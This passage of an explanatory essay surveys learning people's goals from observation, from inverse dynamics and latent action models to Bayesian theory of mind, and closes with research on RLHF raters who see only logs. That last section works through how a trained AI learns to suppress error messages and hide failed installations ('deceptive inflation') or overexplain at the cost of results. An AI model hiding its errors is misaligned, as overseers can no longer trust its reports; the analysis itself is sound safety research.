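2. It uses this experience to train an inverse dynamics model, which takes two successive states and gives the probability of each action that could have led from the first to the second.
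3. It applies the model to the demonstrator's recordings and labels each step with the most likely action.
4. It clones the labelled recordings in the usual way.

The learner can then try out its clone, add the new experience to the model's training data and repeat. The model uses only the part of the state that describes the learner's body, such as the angles of an arm's joints, and not things like the position of a target. One round of practice can therefore be used for many tasks.

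Torabi and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks, with trained programs as demonstrators. The learner practised for 1,000 steps before balancing a pole on a cart and for 500,000 before making a four-legged robot run. They compared the method with three others that received the demonstrator's actions. All four methods balanced the pole perfectly. Torabi's method came close to the best of the others with the four-legged robot but did worse at driving a weak car up a hill. Two of the other methods also learned by trial and error and needed at least 40 times as many steps to reach the same performance.

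### When the wind moves the boat

An inverse model can be well trained and still give the wrong answer. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*, write the probability it should give as

P(a | s, s′) = P(s′ | s, a) × π(a | s) / Σ P(s′ | s, b) × π(b | s)

where s and s′ are the states before and after, and the sum runs over every possible action b. The first factor describes how the world works, which the learner can find out by practising. The second is the policy of whoever is acting. During practice that is the learner, but in the recordings it is the demonstrator, whose policy the learner doesn't yet know.

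In a made-up example, a toy boat floats on a pond. Running the motor for one time step moves the boat one metre east, and so does a gust of wind, which comes in 20% of steps. The owner wants the boat to stay where it is and never runs the motor. A video of the boat shows it staying still in 80% of steps and moving one metre east in the other 20%.

The learner practises by running the motor in half of all steps. Among its own one-metre moves, the share caused by the motor is

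(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 80%

It therefore labels every one-metre move in the video "motor on", although the motor was off each time. The clone runs the motor at random in 20% of steps and the wind still blows, so it travels twice as far as the owner's boat. A learner that infers goals from the same labels would conclude that the owner was edging towards the east bank, and a longer video wouldn't correct this.

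Even without wind, two actions can produce the same change. Yang and colleagues give the example of a robot hand, in which countless combinations of joint forces lead to the same pose. Suppose someone lifts a thin glass with a light grip. A firm grip would have looked the same, so a learner that practised mostly with firm grips will label the light grip firm. It may then conclude that the person didn't mind the risk of breaking the glass.

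### Matching the changes instead

Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, dropped the labels altogether. Their learner tries to make the same changes happen as often as the demonstrator did, by whatever actions will do it. As in the third-person method of Stadie and colleagues, a classifier supplies the reward. It looks at pairs of successive states and estimates D(s, s′), the probability that a pair came from the learner. The classifier adjusts D to make the following sum as large as possible, while the learner adjusts its policy to make it small:

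E_learner[log D(s, s′)] + E_demonstrator[log(1 − D(s, s′))]

The classifier needs pairs of states because single states may not show the direction of movement. Someone who runs clockwise round a track passes every point as often as someone who runs anticlockwise.

In the boat example, this corrects the mistake. A learner that runs the motor in 20% of steps stays still in only 64% of them and sometimes moves two metres, which the owner's boat never does. The classifier can detect the difference, and the learner matches the video exactly only when it leaves the motor off. But this depends on the learner having the same weather as in the video. On a calm pond, it would have to run the motor in 20% of steps to imitate the effect of the wind. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey, notes the related assumption that the learner can make the same changes as the demonstrator.

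The grip remains a problem, because both grips produce the same changes. Yang and colleagues prove that the difference between matching states with actions and matching only the changes is exactly the disagreement between the two parties' inverse models:

KL(actions given changes) = KL(states and actions) − KL(changes)

Each KL term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learner and the demonstrator. If only one action could have caused each change of state, the left side is zero and the learner loses nothing by not seeing the actions. *On the Guaranteed Almost Equivalence between Imitation Learning from Observation and Demonstration* (2020) argues that this holds for robots without random disturbances, since only one set of motor commands gives the joints a particular acceleration. The argument requires the learner to observe the position and speed of every joint, and an ordinary video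 shows much less.

Yang and colleagues reduce the disagreement, and limit how large it can get, by also rewarding the learner for varied states and actions. Their method outperformed other observation-only methods across seven simulated tasks, but it can't reveal which grip the person used.

### Seventy thousand hours of Minecraft

Random practice also fails when the interesting states are hard to reach. In Minecraft, a player facing a tree must hold down the attack button for 60 consecutive steps to get one log. A program with a 50% chance of pressing the button at each step would succeed once in 2⁶⁰ attempts. For *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) therefore paid people to play while software recorded their key presses and mouse movements.

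They trained an inverse model on 1,962 hours of these recordings. On recordings held out from training, the model identified keypresses with 90.6% accuracy and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movements. The researchers then collected about 270,000 hours of online video, kept roughly 70,000 hours of suitable play, and used the model to label the keypresses and mouse movements in it. A second network learned to play by imitating those labeled actions.

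Guessing an action afterwards is much easier than predicting it. The inverse model had access to later frames, such as one showing the menu that a click had opened, while the clone had to predict each action from past frames alone. When both were trained on the same labelled dataset, the inverse model needed about a hundredth as much of it to match the clone. Later tests suggested that 100 hours of labelled data, costing about $2,000, would have been nearly as useful as the full set.

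Without further training, the clone made an average of 0.19 crafting tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. Baker and colleagues next trained it on videos of the early game, then used reinforcement learning with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The table shows how often it obtained each item within ten minutes.

| Item | Trained program | Human players |
|---|---|---|
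| Iron pickaxe | over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

No earlier program had made a diamond pickaxe. Reinforcement learning from scratch earned almost no reward, so the program clearly learned something useful from the videos. But it learned more about how people play than about what any one player wanted. The labels recorded which keys players pressed but not why, the clone reproduced a mixture of many players' aims, and the goal of making a pickaxe came from the researchers' reward.

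### Inventing codes for the actions

Minecraft players all use the same keys, but a person making coffee has no keyboard to record. Latent action models avoid the need for labels at first by inventing their own codes for actions. An inverse model turns two successive frames, o and o′, into a short list of numbers z. A forward model has to predict the second frame from o and z. The two train together to minimise the squared error of the prediction:

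‖o′ − forward(o, z)‖²

The code z is too small to hold a whole image, so it should record only what changed between frames. A policy then learns to predict these codes, and a small set of examples labelled with actions connects them to real commands.

The demonstrator doesn't cause every change in a video. In *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025) analysed a simple linear version and proved that the code records whatever varies most, regardless of its cause. Suppose z is a single number, the demonstrator's hand moves with a variance of 1, and a passer-by in the background moves with a variance of 4. Encoding the hand leaves an error of 4, while encoding the passer-by leaves an error of 1. Training minimises this error, so z encodes the passer-by's movement, and the policy learns to predict that movement instead of the demonstrator's actions.

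In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, making the code larger didn't keep this kind of movement out of it, but labeling the actions in 1% of the data did. Random sensor noise did little harm. A very predictable demonstrator caused a different problem, because the forward model could infer the action from the first frame and the code no longer had to record it.

*Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (Lee, Cho et al., 2026) tested what the codes contain in an existing model trained on robot video. It used pairs of recordings in which two different-looking robots made the same movement. The inverse model received a frame of the first robot, followed by the next frame from the second robot's recording. If the code held only the movement, the forward model should have drawn the first robot in its new position. Instead, it drew something closer to the second robot, so the code had carried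 over the appearance of the next frame. The paper adds that codes learned from first-person video tend to record the camera's movement. This could be a problem for video from head-mounted cameras.

### Moving backgrounds

Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, measured how much this harms the finished policy. They added background videos, a shaking camera and changes in the robot's colour to four simulated movement tasks. The standard method did worse than cloning the few recordings that had action labels. An improved version doubled the standard method's performance but was only slightly better than cloning.

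Labels helped much more when the researchers used them while the model was still learning its codes, instead of only afterwards. With labels for 2.5% of the data, the policy scored 44% as high as a clone trained on every action, about 4.2 times its score without early labels. Making the codes smaller should remove irrelevant detail, but it tended to remove information about the actions. Cutting them from 8,192 numbers to 64 lowered performance by 63% without early labels and by 16% with them.

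In *Segment to Focus*, Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026) replaced the early labels with a program that outlines the robot in each frame. They scored the forward model only on pixels inside the outline, so recording the background did not improve its score. The table gives each policy's performance as a percentage of the demonstrator's. The movement tasks had all three kinds of distraction, while the robot-arm tasks had only background videos.

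| How the model learned its codes | Movement, plain | Movement, distractions | Robot arm, plain | Robot arm, distractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the whole frame | 24% | 8% | 85% | 64% |
| Predicting only the robot's pixels | 49% | 36% | 83% | 83% |
| With action labels from the start | 61% | 57% | 73% | 78% |

Outlining the robot removed the harm in the robot-arm tasks and much of it in the movement tasks, where labels still did better. It also worked when the outlines were several pixels too large or too small. However, all the distractions were artificial, and a person still has to identify the demonstrator by drawing a box around the robot in the first frame.

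The background may also contain the reason for an action, though Lee and colleagues assume in their analysis that it never does. For example, a driver may brake because another car has pulled in. Deleting that car from the images would create the same problem as the missing tail light on the motorway. Fechner and colleagues avoid this by leaving the whole image in the model's input and applying the outline only to the score.

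More recent methods try to learn the codes without any action labels. *GeoLAM* (2026) learns its codes from human video alone, and *RynnVLA-Latent* (2026) ties them to three-dimensional geometry. *OnlyAct* (2026) extracts codes from an existing large vision model, and they outperform those of earlier label-free methods on robot, navigation, game and driving videos. Geometry or a well-trained vision model may help separate a hand from the background, but neither identifies which of two moving people is the demonstrator.

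### A patrol heard through a wall

Recordings can also have gaps in time. Shahryari and Doshi (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations*, built a robot that had to slip past another robot patrolling a corridor. The learner hid in a side room, where it saw the patroller only occasionally but could always hear it. To decide when to move, it had to infer the patroller's reward, which depended on two features, moving forward and turning round.

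Loudness falls with the square of distance, so a robot two metres away sounds four times as loud as one four metres away. A single reading gives a rough distance but not a direction of travel. The sound rises as the patroller approaches and fades as it leaves, so the learner fitted a curve to the loudness during each step to infer the direction.

Noise makes any one guess unreliable, so the learner used expectation–maximisation, which alternates between filling in the hidden data and updating the explanation. It starts with an arbitrary reward and the policy that follows from it. In the expectation step, it gives each possible route a probability proportional to

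P(s₀) × Π P(oᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ) × P(aᵢ | sᵢ) × P(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here s₀ is the starting state and Π multiplies the terms for every step i. The terms measure how well the state and action fit what the learner heard or saw, how likely the current policy is to choose that action, and how likely the action is to lead to the next state. The learner then averages the number of forward moves and turns over all routes, giving more weight to the more likely ones. When there are too many routes to list, it uses a random sample of them.

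In the maximisation step, the learner looks for the reward that would make a patroller move forward and turn that often. It uses a maximum-entropy model, which applies the exponential form of the softmax rule to whole routes. The new reward gives a new policy, which changes the probabilities of the routes. The learner repeats both steps until the averages settle.

The same procedure can correct the mistake about the toy boat. The learner first assumes that the owner runs the motor half the time, so it attributes 80% of the one-metre moves to the motor, or 16% of all steps. It then recalculates using 16% as its assumption. The estimate falls to 8.6%, then 5.5%, then 3.8%, and continues towards the correct answer of zero. This works because the learner has the correct figure for how often gusts come. If it assumed they came in only 10% of steps, the estimate would settle at 10%, and the owner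 would still seem to be heading east.

Shahryari and Doshi ran each of three strategies ten times with real robots, allowing 30 minutes per run. A run succeeded if the learner reached its goal without being seen.

| Strategy | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Expectation–maximisation | 7 of 10 |
| Most likely state and action at each moment | 4 of 10 |
| Setting off at a random time | 1 of 10 |

The second strategy treats each moment separately, so a burst of noise can make the patroller seem to jump along the corridor. Each method had only ten runs, so the difference between seven and four could easily be chance, though the difference between seven and one probably isn't. In simulation, expectation–maximisation also did better than the second strategy as the noise increased, and adding the microphone to the learner's partial view improved its results.

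## A walker who does not know which food trucks have come

The robot hiding in the side room knew less than the patroller it was listening to. A demonstrator can also know less than the learner, as did the person who set out for a closed café. People seem to allow for this kind of ignorance without effort, and *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) models how they do it.

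Their first experiment uses short animations that show a university campus from above. A hungry student leaves his office to buy lunch from a food truck. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican trucks visit the campus, but it has only two parking spots, and one may be empty. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, turns back and eats at the Korean one.

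Viewers judged that he liked Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese. They also thought he had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears in the animation. He would have stopped at the first truck if he liked Korean food best, or stayed at the Lebanese truck when he found it if that was his favorite. That leaves Mexican as his favorite, and he chose the Korean truck over the Lebanese one, so Korean ranks second.

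A learner that assumes he knew which trucks had come has to treat his trip round the building as a random error on the way to the Korean truck. It also learns nothing about his taste for Mexican food, because he couldn't have chosen it.

### From the walk back to the wish

Psychologists call the ability to work out what others believe and want "theory of mind". Baker and colleagues' model treats the walker as someone who plans sensibly but knows only what he has seen or guessed, then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from his movements. For a single step,

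P(B₀, B₁, D, O, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) × P(B₁ | O, B₀) × P(O | S) × P(B₀, D, S)

Here S is the situation, including where the trucks are, and O is what the walker observes. B₀ is his belief before he looks, and B₁ is his belief afterwards. D is how much he likes each truck, and A is the action he takes. The symbol ∝ means the observer computes the right side for every combination and scales the results to sum to 1.

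From right to left, the factors are:

- P(B₀, D, S), how plausible the combination was before he moved. The model starts with roughly equal weight on all beliefs and tastes.
- P(O | S), what he can see from where he stands, which is anything in his line of sight.
- P(B₁ | O, B₀), how a look changes his belief. Once he sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, he gives the Mexican truck no chance of being there.
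- P(A | B₁, D), how likely he is to take this action. This is the softmax rule again, but it uses the rewards he expects given his belief, less a small cost for each step.

The model repeats the calculation at every step of the walk. The walker's beliefs can change along the way, but his tastes stay the same. Ordinary IRL keeps only the last of these factors and uses the true state in place of his belief.

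### How well the model matches people

In the first experiment, 16 people watched 73 scenarios with different buildings, trucks and paths. They rated how much the walker liked each truck and what he had first believed about the far spot.

The second experiment reversed the problem. The 176 participants knew the walker's tastes but couldn't see the food carts. He liked Afghani food best, then Burmese, then Colombian, and either the Afghani or the Burmese cart might be closed. Participants had to use his path in each of 19 scenarios to judge where the carts were. In one scenario he sees the cart to the north, walks on until he can see the one to the west, then goes back and eats at the north one. Most people concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north and the Afghani cart in the west, where he must have found it closed.

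The table gives the correlation between each model and the average human judgement. A value of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Model | Tastes | First beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Walker knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Simple rules about direction of movement | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

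The version that assumes true beliefs still infers some of the walker's tastes correctly, because people usually walk towards what they like. It can't infer what the walker believes, because it assumes those beliefs are always true. The movement rules matched the belief ratings about as well as the full model did, but Baker and colleagues had to fit the rules' weights separately for each experiment.

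The figure of 0.91 for tastes is less impressive than it looks, because the model mainly captures large differences between types of scenario. The 73 scenarios fall into seven types, such as "looks behind the building and turns back", and most of the variation in people's ratings was between types. Within a type, the model's predictions had almost no correlation with the ratings.

The animated walker has no real tastes, so the experiments can show that the model's inferences match people's, but not that either set of inferences is correct. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may expect others to act more rationally than they do.

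The second experiment is also relevant to the walker whose detour the robot couldn't explain. An observer who already knows what someone wants can use a detour as evidence that something is in the way.

### A closed noodle shop

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes someone who walks to a vegetarian café by a long route that passes a closed noodle shop. Whether the route suggests that the walker likes noodles depends on whether they knew the shop was closed.

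As an example with made-up numbers, suppose the walker is equally likely to like noodles best or not, and equally likely to think the shop is open or to know it is closed. A walker who likes noodles best and thinks the shop is open takes this route 80% of the time, and any other walker takes it 10% of the time.

| Likes noodles best | Thinks the shop is open | Probability before | Chance of this route | Probability after |
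|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 25% | 80% | 73% |
| Yes | No | 25% | 10% | 9% |
| No | Yes | 25% | 10% | 9% |
| No | No | 25% | 10% | 9% |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the two before it, divided by the sum of those products (0.275). The probability that the walker likes noodles best rises from 50% to 82%, and so does the probability that they thought the shop was open.

An observer who is certain that the walker thought the shop was open infers a probability of 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) ≈ 89% that the walker likes noodles. One who is certain that the walker knew it was closed gets 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.1) = 50% and has learned nothing about the walker's taste for noodles. Evans and colleagues' model, which covers many possible strengths of liking and belief, gives the same pattern. A learner whose own map wrongly shows the shop as open would make a worse mistake, concluding that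 someone who walks past it dislikes noodles.

A person who knows that the shop is closed might still go the long way to avoid a doughnut shop on the short route. Evans and colleagues also model people who give too much weight to immediate pleasures. Someone like this may prefer the café when they set out but foresee that they would give in if they passed the doughnut shop.

In the first experiment, 120 people knew that the walker had accurate information and had already seen two trips that suggested a preference for the café. Those who saw the long route gave the highest rating to the explanation that the walker was avoiding temptation. In the second, 40 people with no background information saw the long route with the noodle shop closed and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation. Another 31 people explained a trip to a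 doughnut shop when another branch was nearer, and some suggested that the walker didn't know about the nearer one. For both trips, the three leading explanations were the same for the model and the participants.

Viewers therefore explained the long route differently when they did not know that the walker was well informed, as the table predicts. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the first group had evidence that the walker liked the café and chose from a list of explanations, while only the second group saw a closed shop.

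In a third experiment, 50 people watched someone eat doughnuts twice and go to the café once. Just over half (54%, with a margin of 7 points) thought the person really preferred the café, and the model gave this a probability of 59%. Both figures are close to an even split, but a learner that only counted choices would have favoured doughnuts.

### Wrong about the controls

People can also be wrong about what their actions do. A beginner sailing a dinghy may push the tiller left to go left, but the boat will turn right. A learner that assumes the sailor understands tillers will infer that they wanted to go right.

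Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, deal with this in two stages. The learner first watches the person attempt tasks with known goals and infers what the person thinks each action does. It then uses those inferred beliefs to work out the person's goals in new tasks. Both stages use the same equation for the value of an action:

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], with s′ drawn from T(s′ | s, a)

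T gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. R is the reward, V(s′) is the value of continuing from the next state, and γ sets the weight given to later rewards. The person chooses actions by applying the softmax rule to Q. Ordinary IRL uses the true T to solve for R, whereas the first stage of Reddy and colleagues' method uses the known R to solve for the T that the person seems to believe. If the learner knows that the sailor is trying to reach a buoy, and the sailor keeps pushing the tiller towards it, the best-fitting T has left and right reversed.

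A single task isn't enough for this, because the learner could explain any behaviour by supposing that the person thinks every action leads straight to the goal. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different goals. They also tried assuming that the person only imagines outcomes that some real action could produce, so the sailor may confuse left with right but doesn't expect the boat to jump to the buoy.

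In a simulated grid world, ordinary IRL failed to recover the rewards of users with false beliefs about the controls, but IRL recovered them accurately when it used the beliefs inferred in the first stage. Estimating beliefs and rewards together from the same behaviour worked better than guessing but much worse than the two-stage method.

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They played as if gravity were weaker than it was, and crashed often. The learner fitted a slower version of the game to their play. It then used this version to work out where a player expected each command to take the craft, and chose the command that would actually take it there.

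With this help, players significantly increased how often they landed successfully, and they crashed less. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. They also increased their actions from 18 a minute to 84, while the craft's average speed fell by 30%.

These results show that the inferred beliefs were useful, but not that the players held them. Someone who understands gravity perfectly but reacts slowly would also play as if the game were slower. A slower craft is easier to land whatever the player believes, and the players had practised without help before the learner assisted them. The method also assumes that beliefs stay the same during play, and for tasks with continuous movement the researchers described those beliefs with at most seven numbers.

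### Why choices settle neither belief nor desire

Reddy and colleagues could infer beliefs because they knew the goals. When an observer knows neither, different combinations of belief and goal can explain the same action. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011), an earlier version of the food-truck work, gives the example of Harold, who crosses the campus on a Sunday and finds the library locked. He may have thought it was open. Or he may have been almost sure it was closed but needed a book so badly that a small chance was worth the walk. If he is carrying a book that is due the next day, he may only want the night drop box.

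The food-truck walk has the same ambiguity. Let p be the probability the walker gives to finding the Mexican truck, and let d be how much more he would enjoy it than the Korean one, measured in minutes of walking he would put up with. If looking behind the building takes c extra minutes, it is worth doing when

p × d > c

Suppose c is 2. A walker who is 90% sure the Mexican truck has come and mildly prefers it (d = 3) will go and look. So will a walker who thinks there is a 10% chance it has come but craves Mexican food (d = 30). Both take the same path and turn back when they see the Lebanese truck.

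Poor planning can also look like a false belief or an unusual preference. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) showed 18 people a maze in which a player needs single-use keys to reach a gem. In one scenario, the player spends a key on the first of two doors before collecting the others, then gets stuck at the second. Viewers recognised which gem the player wanted as soon as the first door opened. The estimate from a standard softmax model shifted towards a different gem, the only one the player could still reach. A model of a player who plans only a few steps ahead matched people's judgements much better, with a correlation of 0.87 over 16 scenarios. The player could see the whole maze, so a learner that allowed only for false beliefs would have tried to explain the mistake by a false belief the player didn't have.

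Armstrong and Mindermann's argument covers all these cases, because beliefs and planning errors are both part of what they call the planning rule. They prove that many rewards fit the same behaviour, and also that for any sensible account of a person, there is another of about the same complexity in which every preference is reversed. The reversed walker hates Mexican food most and always goes after whatever he expects to like least. Both accounts predict the same action in every possible situation, so watching him in more places can't show which is right.

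This limits how safe a learner can be. Whatever policy it adopts, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward consistent with the person's behaviour. To guarantee a smaller loss, the learner needs assumptions that it can't infer from that behaviour.

Economists reached a similar result by counting unknowns. Rawat and Rust explain that in a problem with n states and m actions, complete knowledge of someone's behaviour amounts to n × (m − 1) numbers. Their rewards, their beliefs about what each action leads to, and their patience amount to

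1 + n × (m − 1) + n² × m

With ten states and three actions, that is 20 known numbers and 321 unknown ones, of which 300 describe beliefs.

When economists don't know what people believe, they usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. This is weaker than assuming that people know the truth. If the Mexican truck comes on three days in ten, a walker with rational expectations gives it a 30% chance every day, so he will often be disappointed but won't be wrong on average. The assumption would suit someone who has worked on the campus for years, but not a new student, or the Lunar Lander players if they really did underestimate gravity. Rawat and Rust point out that IRL methods which learn directly from recorded outcomes also make this assumption implicitly.

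### Ways to narrow the possibilities

Working out what the person could have seen can reduce the number of explanations. In the food-truck animations, shading marked everything outside the walker's view. He can't have known which truck was in the far spot until he rounded the building, when he must have seen it. The 2011 paper tested how much this matters with a model whose walker has beliefs but never updates them. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.61 for tastes and 0.39 for beliefs, compared with 0.90 and 0.76 for the full model. But lines of sight don't show what he believed when he left his office.

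Sometimes the reward is known in advance. Rawat and Rust describe work by Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025) on professional tennis, where we can reasonably assume that a server wants to win the game. With the reward fixed, the researchers could infer what servers believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chances of winning. They argue that distorted beliefs explain why professionals don't serve as well as they could.

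Another option is to watch the person in different situations, but not every difference helps. Suppose researchers keep moving the far parking spot and find that the walker will go up to 4 extra minutes to look. This shows that p × d = 4, which fits p = 0.8 and d = 5 as well as p = 0.4 and d = 10. Moving the spot again won't show which pair is right. If they put up a notice saying that the Mexican truck has come, p becomes 1. If the walker then goes up to 10 extra minutes, d is 10, so p must be 0.4 on ordinary days.

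This works only if he reads the notice, trusts it and has the same tastes on both days. It also depends on him trying to get food he likes, so it rules out the mild optimist or the desperate pessimist but not Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed walker. Rawat and Rust cite a related proof by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) that an observer can recover someone's rewards, up to a constant, by watching them in two environments that work differently enough. The proof doesn't help if the person misunderstands how the environments work.

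The observer could also ask the walker what he expected to find. If he says he thought there was a 40% chance that the Mexican truck had come, and the trip took 2 minutes, then d must be more than 5. In everyday life this is probably the easiest method. But he may misremember once he has seen what was there, and some beliefs are hard to put into words. For example, few Lunar Lander players could say how strong they thought gravity was. An answer is also behaviour, so the observer still has to assume that the walker is trying to tell the truth.

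### Giving the problem to a language model

People seem to supply the missing assumptions from their general knowledge of other people. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that they share many of these assumptions. A language model trained on human writing might have picked them up too.

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) tested GPT-4o on a task like the food trucks. A walker starts in a room with a view of an open Chinese restaurant, goes through two more rooms until the Japanese restaurant comes into view, then turns back and eats Chinese food. On the way, the walker passes up an open Mexican restaurant. If the Japanese restaurant is closed, the best explanation is that the walker likes Japanese food most, then Chinese, then Mexican.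 If it is open, the walk doesn't suggest any strong preference.

GPT-4o had to divide its confidence among 20 possible descriptions of the walker's tastes, starting with 5% on each. The researchers judged that one description best fitted the closed case and that three fitted the open case, including one in which the walker chooses at random.

For each description, their own method uses the language model to estimate how likely a person with those tastes would be to make each move, given what they had seen so far. Bayes' rule then combines these estimates, which correspond to P(A | B₁, D) in Baker and colleagues' formula.

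| Method | Best explanation, restaurant closed | Three fitting explanations, restaurant open |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 15% |
| GPT-4o asked directly | 1.2% | 12.6% |
| ReAct (reasoning in rounds) | 3.7% | 21.7% |
| Reflexion (reviewing its own answers) | 0.3% | 10.4% |
| All the steps in one prompt | 11.9% | 28.6% |
| Separate steps with Bayes' rule | 48.4% | 41.8% |

When asked directly, GPT-4o ended up with less confidence in the best explanation than it started with. ReAct and Reflexion grew more confident that the walker preferred Chinese food, which explains why the walk ended at the Chinese restaurant but not why the walker first went past it. When the facts were changed so that the Japanese restaurant was open, the method with separate steps also correctly lowered its confidence in a strong preference for Japanese food, to 0.3%.

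GPT-4o is several generations old, so these figures are better evidence for splitting up the inference than for what current models can do without help. The prompts stated which rooms had a view of which restaurant, so the model didn't have to work out lines of sight. The test used one path with two versions of the facts and ran each method ten times per version. It scored only the inferred tastes, so a model could pick the right ones from the list without being able to say what the walker believed.

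## A human rater who sees less than the AI being rated

Developers of language models often learn what people want by asking them to compare examples of an AI's behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater looks at two attempts at a task and picks the better one. The developers fit a reward that would explain many such choices, then train the AI to maximise it. The rater takes the demonstrator's place, because the learner has to explain the rater's choices.

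The usual model of these choices is again the softmax rule, applied to G(s), the total reward for everything that happened in attempt s. If the rater sees everything, enough choices determine G up to an added constant, which doesn't change which policy is best. But an AI agent may do much of its work out of the rater's sight. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what the learner infers in that case.

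### A failed installation that leaves no trace

Suppose the rater reads only a log, O(s). The rater forms a belief B(s′ | O(s)) about what may have happened, and judges the attempt by the reward they expect under that belief. A learner that assumes the rater saw everything will then fit

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

where the sum runs over everything the rater thinks could have happened. Two attempts that leave the same log get the same score, however different they were.

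In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an AI has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, the software that lets programs use Nvidia's graphics cards. Installing the driver adds 1 to the reward. Installing CUDA adds 10, but a failed attempt subtracts 5. The AI can also add a command that suppresses error messages, and hiding a failure with it subtracts a further r.

Suppose r = 1 and CUDA installs successfully half the time. When the log shows only the driver, the rater thinks it equally likely that the AI stopped there (worth 1) or hid a failure (worth −5), so the log scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. A failure that appears in the log scores −4, so hiding it raises the score by 2 even though it makes the true result worse by 1.

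| What the AI does after installing the driver | True average | Average as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

An AI trained on these ratings learns to hide its errors. Lang and colleagues show that this happens whenever the rater puts the probability of a hidden failure below 5/(5 + r), or 83% here. A rater who put it at 90% would score the bare log −4.4, so the AI would do better to log its failures.

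Too much suspicion causes a different problem. If CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, the AI should stop after installing the driver, which earns 1. But with 90% suspicion, stopping scores −4.4, while trying CUDA openly scores −2.5. The AI therefore tries an installation that will probably fail, because the error message would show that it isn't hiding anything.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

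Lang and colleagues define the two failures by how far the rater's score is from the truth. For each attempt, the overestimation error is G_obs − G if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The underestimation error is G − G_obs if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Let E⁺ and E⁻ be the averages of these errors under a policy, J the policy's average true reward and J_obs its average score from the rater. Compared with the best policy, a trained policy shows

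- deceptive inflation if E⁺ and J_obs are both higher, so that it looks better partly because the rater overestimates it more
- overjustification if E⁻ and J are both lower, so that it corrects the rater's underestimate at the expense of the real result

Hiding errors in the first CUDA example raises E⁺ from 0 to 1.5, which is deceptive inflation. The hopeless installation lowers E⁻ from 5.4 to 0 and J from 1 to −2.5, which is overjustification. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student spending a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

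Their theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observation, and that the rater follows the softmax rule using the expected reward under their belief. It also assumes that the learner has unlimited comparisons and treats the rater as having seen everything. Training then finds a policy with the highest J_obs. If this policy is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy has a lower J_obs, the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

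The proof starts from an identity that holds for every policy:

E⁺ − E⁻ = J_obs − J

Moving from the best policy to the trained one raises J_obs and lowers J, so the right side goes up. The left side must go up too, so E⁺ rises or E⁻ falls. Since J_obs has risen and J has fallen, either change meets one of the definitions.

"Deceptive" here describes the effect on the rater's errors and doesn't require the AI to intend anything. The theorem doesn't limit the size of the errors or imply that the trained policy looks better than it is. Lang and colleagues give an example where RLHF picks an action that is better than it looks, because an even better action looks the same to the rater as a terrible one.

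The failures would disappear if the rater knew the AI's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly. In the first CUDA example, such a rater would know that the AI hides every failure and would score the bare log at −5. Real raters don't know the policy, and training keeps changing it, so a level of suspicion that was right at the start may soon be too low.

### Evidence from trained models

Lang and colleagues checked their calculations by training small programs on the choices of a simulated rater. In the CUDA example, the programs switched from hiding errors to logging them at exactly the level of rater suspicion that the calculations predicted. The result confirms the calculations for a rater who follows the assumed rule, but it isn't evidence about people or large models.

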